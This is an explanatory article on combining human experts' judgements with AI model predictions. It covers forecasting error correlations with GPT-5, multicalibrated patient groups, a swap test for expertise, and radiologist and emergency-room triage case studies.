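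The surgeon doesn't need this caution with enough joint data to know exactly how the two sets of estimates relate to the truth. The surgeon can then use any new information in the model's estimates, even when the errors have a strong positive correlation. Byun and Wilder prove similar results for yes-or-no decisions about whether to invest in a project. They also show that errors in opposite directions still guarantee a gain under much weaker assumptions than normal distributions.

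### GPT-5 and human forecasters

Byun and Wilder looked for shared errors in two collections of human predictions. The first contains 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. They compared these with forecasts from GPT-5. The second contains people's predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments run between 2016 and 2022. GPT-5-mini predicted the same effects.

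They also tried several prompts designed to make the models' errors less like people's. The contrarian prompt asked for an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. In the table, the human error is the squared error of people's predictions after the best statistical recalibration. The last column shows the squared error of a cautious rule that combines people's predictions with the model's.

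| | Error correlation | Model's error | Human error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary prompt | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian prompt | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments, ordinary prompt | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, contrarian prompt | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

Something is wrong with the ForecastBench results that seem to show a striking case of shared mistakes. Before recalibration, the human forecasts had a squared error of 0.514. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), other published results on ForecastBench give 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasting. Those scores are for each group's median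 forecast, as *ForecastBench* (2024) explains. A median usually beats a typical individual, but that could hardly account for the difference between about 0.1 and 0.514.

Byun and Wilder do not explain the figure. Forecasts in the data may have been matched with the wrong questions. But random mismatches alone would not be enough, because they could not push the squared error above 0.5 if the average forecast equalled the share of events that happened.

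Reversed outcomes, with "yes" recorded as "no", would fit better. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to every event in a set, and 20% of them happen. The correct squared error is 0.16, but reversing the outcomes raises it to 0.52. These are close to the reported 0.154 and 0.514. Reversed outcomes would also help explain why the contrarian prompt, which told GPT-5 to disagree with typical forecasters, cut its error by more than half. This evidence is circumstantial, and only checking the data could settle the cause.

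Even with correct outcomes, a correlation of 0.963 could greatly overstate how far people and GPT-5 share mistakes. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, part of it comes from chance that no forecaster could have predicted. Two people who forecast a 50% chance of heads before every toss of a fair coin are both off by 50 points in the same direction on each toss, so their errors correlate perfectly, although neither has made a mistake. Unlike a simple correlation across all the questions, Byun and Wilder's condition avoids this problem by comparing errors among cases with the same true outcome.

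The ForecastBench figures are not good evidence about how similar GPT-5's mistakes are to people's, or about how contrarian prompting changes GPT-5's mistakes. The theorem still holds because it does not depend on these data.

The survey results have no comparable warning sign. There the errors had a modest positive correlation, and combining the predictions reduced squared error by about 3% compared with the recalibrated human predictions. The contrarian prompt made GPT-5-mini's predictions worse, but the combination improved by about 6%. As with the blood-test model, the less accurate source was more useful to someone who already had good information. However, this was the only one of 12 pairings of prompt and data set in which the correlation changed from positive to negative, and 43 experiments are a small sample. It would be risky to expect the same prompt to work elsewhere or with newer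 models.

A rule for combining human and model predictions may also fail on a topic it wasn't fitted to. Byun and Wilder fitted a weighted combination of the two to all but one topic, then tested it on the topic left out. For survey experiments on how framing an issue affects opinion, it did almost as well as a combination fitted to that topic. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, its squared error was about six times as high.

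## Using human judgement where the model cannot tell cases apart

A doctor's judgement may improve predictions a great deal for some patients and not at all for others, so a single rule for weighing it against the model's prediction will often give it too much or too little weight. A hospital could instead look for groups of patients whom the model cannot tell apart and check whether the doctor can. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turned this idea into a method with a mathematical guarantee.

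### Patients with identical records

Suppose two patients have identical records, including their blood results and pulse. Any model that uses only the records has to give both the same probability of bleeding. If the doctor admits only one of them, and only that one bleeds, the doctor either was lucky or noticed something that isn't in the records. One such pair proves little, but a long run of them would show that the doctor has information the model doesn't have.

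Alur, Laine and colleagues built a statistical test on this reasoning in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). The test pairs patients with identical records and swaps the doctor's two decisions in each pair with probability one half. If the doctor knows nothing relevant beyond the record, the swapped decisions should be as accurate as the real ones on average. The test repeats the random swapping many times and counts how often the swapped decisions are at least as accurate as the doctor's.

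For example, suppose there are 20 pairs in which one patient bled and the doctor admitted exactly one. Swapping the decisions within a pair turns two right decisions into two wrong ones, or the reverse. If the doctor admitted the right patient in 15 of the 20 pairs, random swapping would do at least as well only about 2% of the time.

An expert can pass this test and still predict much worse than a model. To adapt an example from Alur and colleagues, suppose the recorded complexity of an operation either adds 30 minutes to its usual length or takes 30 off. The condition of the patient's tissue, which only the surgeon can judge, adds or takes off another 10. The model gets the effect of complexity exactly right but can't account for the tissue, so it is always off by 10 minutes. The surgeon notices both factors but counts each as 10 minutes, so is always off by 20. Yet anyone who sees both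 predictions can work out the length exactly. When the model predicts 30 extra minutes, the surgeon predicts 20 extra if the tissue is difficult and none if it is easy, so the operation will take 40 extra minutes in the first case and 20 in the second.

Identical records are hard to find for this test. In their emergency-room study, Alur and colleagues found that most patients were almost unique even on the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score. No two chest X-rays are the same either. Researchers can pair patients with similar records instead, but the doctor may then be responding to the recorded differences, so less similar pairs give weaker evidence.

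### Indistinguishable groups

The 2024 method relaxes the requirement by letting patients in a group have different records, as long as no available model can use the differences to predict who will bleed. The available models form the **model class**, the set of predictive models that someone could feasibly use for the task. This might be all linear scores, all decision trees up to a certain depth, or eight particular programs.

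Let *Y* be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *f* be the prediction of a model in the class. A set of cases is an **indistinguishable group** if, within it, every model in the class satisfies

|Cov(*f*, *Y*)| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. In other words, inside the group, higher predictions hardly go with more bleeds, whichever model makes them. A **multicalibrated partition** divides all cases into indistinguishable groups. The groups themselves can differ greatly in risk. If 5% of patients bleed in one group and 60% in another, it is very useful to know which group a patient belongs to, but the models have little to add after that.

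For example, if the class contains only the model that gave 20% to five of the ten patients with possible bleeds and 60% to the other five, each set of five is an indistinguishable group. The model gives everyone in a group the same number, so its covariance with the outcome within that group is zero.

When α is above zero, the condition is looser than it may look. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the share of the group that the model flags and *d* is the difference in bleeding rates between flagged and unflagged patients. A tolerance of 0.01 allows a difference of 4 percentage points if the model flags half the group, 11 points if it flags 10%, and any difference if it flags 1%. A group of 1,000 patients could therefore count as indistinguishable even if it included ten whom a model in the class can identify as certain to bleed.

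### Why the model class matters

Suppose that patients bleed when exactly one of two recorded signs is present.

| Sign A | Sign B | Patients | Bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 10 | 0 |
| absent | present | 10 | 10 |
| present | absent | 10 | 10 |
| present | present | 10 | 0 |

Half the patients with sign A bleed, and so do half of those without it. The same is true of sign B. Each sign therefore has zero covariance with bleeding, and so does any linear score, because it adds up points for each sign. For the class of linear scores, all 40 patients form one indistinguishable group with α = 0.

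A two-level decision tree that splits on sign A and then on sign B predicts every case correctly. If the class includes such trees, a multicalibrated partition has to separate the 20 patients with exactly one sign from the other 20. Even a small change to the class can matter, such as adding a cut-off to a linear score. The rule "admit anyone with at least one sign" has this form. It flags 30 patients, 20 of whom bleed, and its covariance with bleeding is 1/8.

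A doctor who has learned the pattern would admit exactly the right 20 patients. This doctor has a perfect signal compared with linear scores but adds nothing to two-level trees. The doctor has no side information, because both signs are in the record. An expert can therefore beat a model class either by knowing something that is not in the record or by using the record in a way that no model in the class can. A better model could replace the doctor who learned the pattern, but no model could replace a doctor who noticed grey skin unless someone started recording it.

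Alur and colleagues let the user choose the class. At one extreme, the class contains a single score, and each group is everyone with the same score. At the other, it contains every possible function of the record, and each group can hold only patients whose records imply the same risk. Any signal from the doctor within such a group must come from side information, but finding these groups would require knowing everyone's true risk. Most useful classes lie between these extremes, and forming groups for them is itself difficult.

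### The method

Once the groups exist, the method is short:

1. In each group, collect past cases with the expert's judgement and the outcome.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the judgement alone, such as a straight line.
3. For a new case, find its group and apply that group's formula to the expert's judgement.

The model gave five of the ten patients a 20% risk of bleeding. The doctor admitted two of them, one of whom bled, and sent home the other three, none of whom bled. For this group, the formula therefore predicts a 50% risk for a patient the doctor admits and 0% for one the doctor sends home. The doctor admitted everyone in the 60% group, so the decisions don't distinguish between those patients and the prediction stays at 60%.

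The squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.10 in the first group and from 0.20 to 0.17 over all ten patients. The doctor's decisions, if we read them as predictions of 100% or 0%, have a squared error of 0.30. By this measure the method achieves complementarity, although a real hospital would need far more patients and would have to test the formula on new ones.

The weight on the doctor's judgement can differ from group to group. Where the judgement has no linear relation to the outcome, the weight is zero and the best linear prediction is the group's average outcome. Where the doctor is wrong more often than chance, the weight is negative. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg's no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out weighting the judgement this way, because the formulas come from joint data on judgements and outcomes.

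The judgement can be a single number or something richer, such as a doctor's written notes, if a model can turn them into a prediction. A yes-or-no answer is easier to collect but loses information. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that even the best possible combination of a model's probabilities with a person's single answer generally fails to preserve the person's calibration.

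Like the methods for exchanging probabilities, the formulas work only if the doctor's judgement keeps the same meaning, and that meaning may change if the doctor sees the model's estimate first. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) extends the idea of indistinguishability to people whose answers depend on what the AI shows them.

### Why it works

Let *J* be the expert's judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Theorem 4.1 in the paper compares the best straight line in a group with any model *f* in the class:

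squared error of the line + 4 Cov(*Y*, *J*)² ≤ squared error of *f* + 2α

So if α is close to zero, the line beats every model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome. The proof relies on three facts about the group.

*No model does much better than the group's average.* Predicting the average outcome for everyone gives a squared error of Var(*Y*). The squared error of a model *f* is at least Var(*Y*) + Var(*f*) − 2 Cov(*f*, *Y*). Since Var(*f*) ≥ 0 and Cov(*f*, *Y*) ≤ α, this error is at least Var(*Y*) − 2α.

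Predicting the average of *Y* for every case gives a mean squared error of Var(*Y*). By a standard regression result, the best line based on *J* lowers this error by Cov(*Y*, *J*)²/Var(*J*).

Because *J* lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, which it reaches when half its values are 0 and half are 1. The improvement is Cov(*Y*, *J*)² divided by the variance of *J*, so it is at least 4 Cov(*Y*, *J*)².

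In the 20% group, 40% of patients were admitted, 20% had a bleed, and 20% had a bleed and were admitted. The covariance is therefore 0.20 − (0.20 × 0.40) = 0.12, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 4 × 0.12² ≈ 0.058. The actual improvement was 0.06.

The 2α term can outweigh a modest gain. With α = 0.01, the theorem guarantees an improvement over every model only if the expert's covariance exceeds about 0.07. For a doctor who admits half the group, that means the admitted patients must bleed at least 28 percentage points more often than those sent home. A doctor with a smaller gap may still improve on every model, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The best line never has a higher squared error than the expert's own judgements or the group's average, because it could reproduce either one. With real data, the hospital has to estimate the line, so this holds only approximately,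 and small groups give unreliable estimates.

### Could any model explain the signal?

A hospital deciding whether to automate a task may want to know whether the doctor contributes anything that a model in the class could not. Theorem 4.3 gives a test for classes of models with yes-or-no answers. A model explains the doctor's success in a group if, among its patients who get the same answer from the model, the doctor's judgement has no further relation to the outcome. If any model in the class does this, the covariance between judgement and outcome in that group is at most √(α/2). If the covariance is larger than this in every group, no model in the class explains the doctor's success in any of them.

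With α = 0.01 this threshold is again about 0.07, but a simpler argument gives a much lower one. If the doctor's judgement predicts the outcome only through the model's answer, the covariance between judgement and outcome equals the model's covariance with the outcome multiplied by the difference between the doctor's average judgement of flagged and unflagged patients. The model's covariance is at most α and the difference is at most 1, so the threshold drops to α, or 0.01. For a doctor who admits half the group, a gap in bleeding rates of just over 4 points would be enough, rather than 28. The hospital would also need enough patients to rule out chance.

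### When doctors choose which advice to follow

The same kind of grouping can help when the model gives advice and each doctor decides whether to follow it. Alur and colleagues imagine one doctor who ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients aged 65 or over. The first doctor uses the score only for patients with normal blood pressure and the second only for patients under 65, so the best score for one doctor may not be the best for the other. If doctors could ignore advice in any pattern, only a model that gave every patient's true risk would be best for them all.

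Doctors' habits are probably simpler than that. If the hospital can describe them with, say, shallow decision trees, it can take those trees into account when it forms the groups. Theorem 6.1 then shows that predicting each group's average is nearly as accurate as using any model in the class, for every doctor at once, on the cases where that doctor complies. The shortfall is at most 6α divided by the share of the group on which the doctor complies. With α = 0.001, this bound is 0.01 for a doctor who complies on 60% of a group, but it rises to 0.6, too large to be useful, for one who complies on 1%.

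### Eight models and three radiologists

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of chest X-rays from 500 patients for testing AI models against radiologists. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the correct answer, and three other radiologists read the same X-rays for comparison. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) used these data to compare the three radiologists with eight models that different teams had entered in a public competition. For atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung, the models had an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.59 and the radiologists 0.55, a difference that could be due to chance.

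Alur and colleagues used the eight models as their model class and asked whether radiologists could add anything to them. They ran a standard clustering program on the models' eight yes-or-no answers for each patient to group patients with matching answers, so they did not need to train a new model. Every model had classified all 148 patients in one group as having atelectasis. The other group contained the remaining 352 patients.

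The group of 148 is exactly indistinguishable because all eight answers are the same for everyone in it. Unless that is also true of the other group, the paper's guarantee adds nothing there. Yes-or-no answers either match or differ by a full 1, and if any model's answers differ within a group, the guarantee only limits the covariance to 1/4, which is already the maximum for any two quantities on a scale from 0 to 1.

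The paper gives each radiologist's sensitivity and specificity among the 148 patients. Only a split of 106 patients with atelectasis and 42 without fits all six percentages, so the counts in this table are based on that split.

| | Atelectasis found | Atelectasis missed | Correctly cleared | False alarms | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the models | 106 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 107 |
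| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 29 | 20 | 22 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 7 | 8 | 34 | 107 |

The eight models came from different teams, but they had all been trained on the same large collection of X-rays, and they all raised the same 42 false alarms. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent models would have been.

Radiologist 1 could tell some of these patients apart. Of the 113 patients this radiologist considered ill, 79% had atelectasis, compared with 49% of the 35 the radiologist cleared. The MCC is 0.28, and a relation that strong would arise by chance about once in 1,000 times. The other two radiologists had MCCs of about 0.19, which is weaker evidence that they could do the same.

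Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed all eight models on nearly 30% of patients. This is true when performance is measured by MCC, but any positive correlation with the outcome beats a constant answer on that measure, and the models give the same answer for all of these patients. Radiologist 1 classifies 107 patients correctly, compared with 106 for the models. This radiologist correctly clears 18 of the 42 patients without atelectasis but misses 17 of the 106 with it, so 17 of the 35 cleared patients have the condition. If missing a case is more than about 6% worse than a false alarm, the hospital would do better to treat all 148 patients as ill than to let this radiologist decide. Judging by the MCC, radiologist 2 can also distinguish between these patients to some extent, but would classify nine fewer correctly than the models.

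The study used the radiologists' answers directly, without fitting a formula to them. A fitted formula would predict a 79% chance of illness for patients whom radiologist 1 considers ill and 49% for the rest. Its squared error is 0.187, compared with 0.284 for the models' unanimous "yes". But predicting the group's average of 72% for everyone reduces the error to 0.203. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore comes from replacing an overconfident answer with the group's actual rate, which doesn't require a radiologist.

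The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no side information. They detected something in the images that the eight models' yes-or-no answers did not reflect. Another model might detect it too, and so might the same eight if they gave probabilities instead, which they can do. If a model gave some of the 148 patients 55% and others 99%, those numbers might separate the ill from the healthy as well as radiologist 1 did. The three radiologists may also share some mistakes with the five who set the correct answers. But radiologists in a hospital usually know the patient's history, so Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower limit on what radiologists can add.

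For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), at least two of the three radiologists also had a higher MCC than the models on a sizable minority of patients. The pattern looked similar for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs, but there were too few cases to be sure.

### When a signal changes the decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that tests like these measure the wrong thing, because a signal that never changes a decision has no value. The blood-test model, for example, had no value to a doctor who admits at 50%. They define **boundary regret** as the expected loss, after hearing the person's judgement, from keeping to the action that looked best on the model's prediction alone. It is zero unless the judgement moves the probability across the threshold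 at which a different action becomes best. They prove that the value of consulting the person equals the average boundary regret over the answers the person might give.

Radiologist 1's answer either raises the probability of atelectasis from 72% to 79% or lowers it to 49%, so it can change the decision only if the threshold for treating a patient lies between 49% and 79%.

- If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. An answer of "no" takes the probability just below it. Not treating those 35 patients gives one more correct decision.
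- If a miss is twice as bad, as the radiologists' own recommendations implied in the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, the threshold is 33%. The hospital should treat everyone whatever the radiologist says.
- If a false alarm is twice as bad, the threshold is 67%. Clearing the 35 patients avoids 18 false alarms, which are as bad as 36 misses, and causes 17 misses, so the radiologist is well worth consulting.
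- If a false alarm is five times as bad, the threshold is 83%. The hospital should treat nobody in the group whatever the radiologist says.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on the same X-ray collection with a different model. The votes of five radiologists had set the correct answers, and the researchers scored each radiologist against the other four on five findings. They then looked at the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the radiologist's answer left the best action unchanged in 11% of those cases. The figure was 28% if a miss was five times as bad as a false alarm, and 97% if a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, although the radiologists knew just as much in all three settings.

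This affects which cases a hospital should send to a radiologist who has time for only a few. When costs were equal and the radiologist could review a tenth of the cases, choosing those with the highest expected boundary regret gave 8.8 more correct decisions per 100 cases than no review. Choosing the cases where the radiologist would probably improve the prediction most gave 4.6 more, only slightly better than the 3.9 from choosing at random. A simpler method, which picked the cases closest to the threshold without considering the radiologist, gave 7.4 more, so most of the benefit came from taking the threshold into account.

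The model in this experiment was weak. Reviewing half of the cases raised accuracy by 33 percentage points, so the model alone was right at most 67% of the time. A better model would leave fewer errors for a radiologist to correct, so review would probably improve accuracy less.

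## The difficulty of grouping similar cases

Before a hospital can use a doctor's judgement within a group of similar patients, it has to decide which patients are similar. Suppose its records include 1,000 people with a Glasgow-Blatchford score of 1, of whom 5% had a serious bleed, and 50 people who had taken large amounts of painkillers, of whom 30% did. Patient 1, the man who had taken painkillers, belongs to both groups, but no earlier patient did. The hospital can't tell from these records whether his risk is 5%, 30% or some other figure.

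Philosophers call this the **reference class problem**. It is often raised as an objection to defining probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects other definitions, except those so minimal that it is unclear why a probability should guide anyone's decisions. His solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The risk is then 5% given a score of 1 and 30% given the painkillers, and both figures are correct without contradicting each other. Hájek accepts that this leaves open which one the doctor should act on.

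The rate in a broad group is reliable but may not apply to patient 1. Choosing a narrower group makes the rate more relevant to him, but leaves too few patients to estimate it well. Even if four earlier patients had matched him in every respect and one of them had bled, the true risk for such patients could be anything from under 1% to about 80%.

### Three ways to group emergency patients

Alur and colleagues faced this choice in their study of 3,617 patients with signs of bleeding in the gut, seen at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They counted each decision to admit as a prediction of an adverse outcome, defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. The table compares the doctors with rules that admit everyone above a given Glasgow-Blatchford score.

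| Who decides | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were the least accurate because they admitted nearly everyone, but they missed very few adverse outcomes. Their decisions to send someone home were therefore more informative than their decisions to admit. About 3% of the patients they sent home had an adverse outcome, compared with almost half of those they admitted.

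To find out whether the doctors could tell apart patients who look alike in the data, Alur and colleagues set aside 724 patients for testing and grouped the other 2,893 in three ways.

Patients went into the same group only if they matched on all nine inputs to the score. This produced 669 groups, averaging about four patients each. Most of these groups are too small to show whether the doctors know anything beyond those inputs. Testing 669 groups at the usual 5% level would also produce about 33 false alarms. The standard correction is to divide the 5% by 669, but a group would then need at least 17 patients to pass an exact test, even if the doctors were right about every one.

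Grouping patients by risk score gave much larger groups. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes at most scores, including those just above and below the recommended threshold. But this shows only that doctors add information to this particular score. One patient may score 3 because of a blood test and another because of a fast pulse and heart failure, and a different formula might give them different scores from the same nine inputs.

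Patients can be grouped by what a whole class of models can tell apart. Here the class was every decision tree that asks at most three yes-or-no questions in a row about any of the nine inputs or the score itself. A learning procedure sorted the patients into seven groups, within which no such tree should be much help in predicting outcomes. If doctors can still distinguish between patients within a group, they are adding information that is missing from all of these trees, not just from the score.

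### How boosting forms the groups

The procedure comes from Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*. It is a form of boosting, which means building an accurate model out of many simple ones. It has four steps:

1. Give every patient a starting prediction, rounded to a fixed scale such as multiples of 10%.
2. Put all patients with the same prediction into one group.
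3. In each group, find the model in the class with the lowest squared error for those patients. Replace their predictions with that model's, rounded to the same scale.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round lowers the overall squared error by less than a chosen amount, then keep the groups from before that round.

For example, suppose the model class contains only trees that ask a single question, and the hospital has these 40 patients.

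| Haemoglobin | Pulse | Patients | Bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 10 | 1 |
| normal | fast | 10 | 3 |
| low | normal | 10 | 7 |
| low | fast | 10 | 9 |

Every patient starts with a prediction of 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The most useful single question, about haemoglobin, splits the patients into a group at 20% and a group at 80% and lowers the squared error to 0.16. In the next round, a question about pulse divides each group again, giving predictions of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% and a squared error of 0.15. No further question helps, so the procedure stops with four groups. If patients from different branches had ended up with the same prediction, they would have joined the same group.

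The procedure always ends. Squared error is at most 1 at the start and cannot fall below 0, so if every round has to lower it by at least 0.005, there can be at most 200 rounds.

The procedure can end too early. In the earlier example, where patients bleed when exactly one of two signs is present, no single question does better than predicting 50% for everyone. The procedure would stop immediately and leave all 40 patients in one group, although two questions in a row would predict every case. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove a necessary and sufficient condition on the model class for avoiding this. Whenever the recorded data allow better predictions than the average for some set of patients, at least one model in the class must do slightly better than the average on that set. When this holds, the groups capture nearly everything that can be predicted from the record, so almost any signal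 from a doctor within a group must be side information. A hospital can't easily check this condition, because it probably doesn't know about patterns that all its models miss.

A richer model class makes such gaps less likely but needs more data. Going from three levels to five raises the maximum number of questions in a tree from seven to 31. For Globus-Harris and colleagues' guarantees to hold for new patients, the sample must grow in proportion to a standard measure of the class's richness. The procedure also fits each group separately, so the model for one group doesn't use data from patients in the others. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies this repeated rounding into separate groups as a practical difficulty. It also cites research in which ordinary calibration methods sometimes came closer to multicalibration than holding back some data for a special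 correction step.

A second experiment by Alur and colleagues suggests what can go wrong. People looked at photographs of teams who had just tried to get out of an "escape room", and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The models received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. Alur and colleagues applied boosting with trees up to five levels deep. On 860 new photographs, the resulting model always gave the team either at most a 10% chance or at least a 90% chance of having escaped. If these probabilities had been calibrated, the model would have been wrong about at most 10% of the photographs, but it was wrong about 28%. The trees had evidently learned accidental patterns in the training data.

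People's guesses were related to success within all three groups that this model formed, although even the most accurate set of people was right only 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the model. People probably noticed something in the photographs that the 33 features left out. But with a model this overconfident, it is hard to rule out that another tree of the same depth could have separated the photographs within a group.

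The emergency-room study used shallower trees and changed a group's predictions only if the group had at least 50 patients. Even so, it has too little data to confirm that the seven groups are indistinguishable to within a small tolerance. The 724 test patients average about 100 per group. If a tree flagged half the patients in a group that size, the covariance between the flag and the outcome would have to be about 0.04 for the data to clearly distinguish it from zero. With a tolerance of 0.04, the main theorem on indistinguishable groups allows a shortfall of 0.08, more than half the study's squared error, so it guarantees very little here. As Alur and colleagues point out, a hospital can still test directly whether the doctors' judgement improves predictions within the groups.

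### What the doctors' judgement added

Predicting the average risk of 42% for every patient would give a squared error of about 0.244. Predicting each group's own average reduced it to 0.1442 on the test patients (95% confidence interval 0.1278 to 0.1609). Fitting a line to the doctors' decisions within each group reduced it further, to 0.1362 (0.1211 to 0.1541), but Alur and colleagues conclude that this improvement was not significant.

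That conclusion may be too pessimistic. The two intervals overlap, but both come from the same 724 patients, so an unusually unpredictable set of patients would raise both errors. A better test compares the two predictions patient by patient. If both sets of predictions are roughly calibrated, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.004. The gain of 0.008 is then at least about two standard errors from zero, which would normally count as significant. The doctors probably added something, but not much. Sorting the patients into groups reduced the squared error by about 0.10, and adding the doctors' decisions reduced it by less than a tenth of that.

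A yes-or-no decision to admit is a crude record of what a doctor thinks, especially when doctors admit 86% of patients. A stated probability might have added more, because it could distinguish a patient the doctor was worried about from one admitted as a precaution.

Alur and colleagues then used the groups to determine who should make each decision. For each group, a hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the doctor. They highlight two of the possible policies.

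| Policy | Sensitivity | Patients without an adverse outcome who are admitted | Decisions automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide for everyone | 99.7% | 77.0% | none |
| Admit everyone in the highest-risk group, doctors decide the rest | 99.7% | 77.0% | 7.6% |
| Doctors decide in one middle group only | 97.4% | 53.6% | 86% |

Automating the highest-risk group changed no decisions, because the doctors had already admitted every test patient in it. Automation would make these decisions faster and guard against a tired doctor sending one of these patients home.

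The percentages imply that about 305 of the test patients had an adverse outcome, and that the other policy missed eight of them while the doctors missed one. But the policy also avoided nearly 100 needless admissions, or about 14 for each additional miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless admission, the policy does less harm than the doctors. However, it falls short of US and international guidelines, under which an automatic rule should catch at least 99% of adverse outcomes.

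A simpler policy is to admit everyone with a score above 2 without consulting a doctor. This catches 97% of adverse outcomes and admits 57% of the other patients. The more elaborate policy admits about three percentage points fewer of those patients, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the reduction in needless admissions seems to come from accepting a few more misses, rather than from using the doctors' judgement where it is most valuable.

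### Choosing from 2,187 policies

Three options in each of seven groups give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Alur and colleagues tested all of them on the 724 test patients, then discarded any policy that another one matched or beat on sensitivity, needless admissions and automation. This selection tends to make the remaining policies look better than they are, because some of them did well on these particular patients by chance.

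Suppose 5% of the patients in a low-risk group have adverse outcomes, and the group contains 100 test patients. There is a 12% chance that two or fewer of the 100 will have one. Sending the whole group home would then look much safer than it is, and the comparison would be less likely to rule out policies that do so.

The problem is smaller than the number 2,187 suggests, because the policies are far from independent attempts. They all combine the same 21 pieces, three options for each of seven groups. The policy that automates 7.6% of decisions can't have done better than the doctors through luck, because it made exactly the same decisions as they did. The policy that automates 86% is more suspect, because it leaves one group to the doctors based on a finding from the same test patients, that the doctors' decisions were most informative in that group.

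Even without this bias, the sample would be too small to show whether a policy meets the 99% standard. With eight misses among about 305 adverse outcomes, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 95% to 99%. With one miss, it could still be as low as 98%, so these data can't show that the doctors themselves meet the standard. To show with 95% confidence that it does, a policy would have to catch about 300 adverse outcomes without a miss. A hospital could avoid the bias by choosing a policy on one set of patients and testing only that policy on another, but the second set alone would need to include several hundred adverse outcomes.

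### Pairing near neighbours

A hospital doesn't need to form groups if it only wants to find out whether doctors know something that isn't in the data. The swap test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* exchanges the doctors' decisions between two patients with identical records and checks whether this makes the decisions worse. The test pools all the pairs, so it doesn't matter that most sets of identical patients are tiny.

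Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs among the emergency patients who matched on all nine inputs to the score. For 956 of these pairs, swapping the decisions would not change the number of errors, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Swapping would turn two right decisions into two wrong ones in 42 pairs, and do the reverse in only two. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, each direction would be equally likely, so the imbalance is strong evidence that they knew more. For example, a doctor might learn that a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not an input to the score. The test doesn't show which patients this extra knowledge helps with.

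The 1,000 pairs include 2,000 of the patients. To include nearly everyone, the test has to pair patients who are similar but not identical. Alur and colleagues scaled each of the nine inputs to run from 0 to 1 and measured the straight-line distance between patients. The procedure repeatedly pairs the two closest patients who are still unpaired. With 1,808 pairs, 265 did not match exactly. Across all the pairs, 66 swaps were harmful and four were helpful.

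This measure of distance contains medical assumptions. Two patients who differ only in sex are a distance of 1 apart, and so are two who differ only in having blood pressures at opposite ends of the scale. Most doctors would consider the second pair far less alike. Different inputs or weights would produce different pairs, so choosing a distance measure is another form of the reference class problem.

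When the patients in a pair don't match exactly, the doctor can also respond to differences in their records. If one has slightly lower haemoglobin, that patient is slightly more likely to bleed and the doctor is slightly more likely to admit them. The swap test result would then look like evidence that the doctor knows something beyond the record, even though the haemoglobin level is in it.

These small differences add up over many pairs. For a doctor with no extra knowledge, the two possible ways of assigning the decisions within a pair should be equally likely. Let ε be the largest departure from 50% in any of the *L* pairs. A test that is meant to give false alarms 5% of the time then gives them at most

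5% + 1 − (1 − ε)^*L*

of the time, plus a small amount that depends on how often the test repeats the swapping. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1 percentage points, the limit is about 15%. With ε = 1 percentage point, it is 68%.

In an extreme example, Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three recorded measurements each, and an expert who knew only those measurements. When they paired all 500 cases, the test wrongly indicated every time that the expert had special knowledge. Using only the closest pairs reduces this problem but makes real knowledge harder to detect. In another simulation, the recorded data were useless for predicting the outcome, and the test used one pair for every eight cases. With 1,200 cases, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right about 60% of the time. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the same chance of detection.

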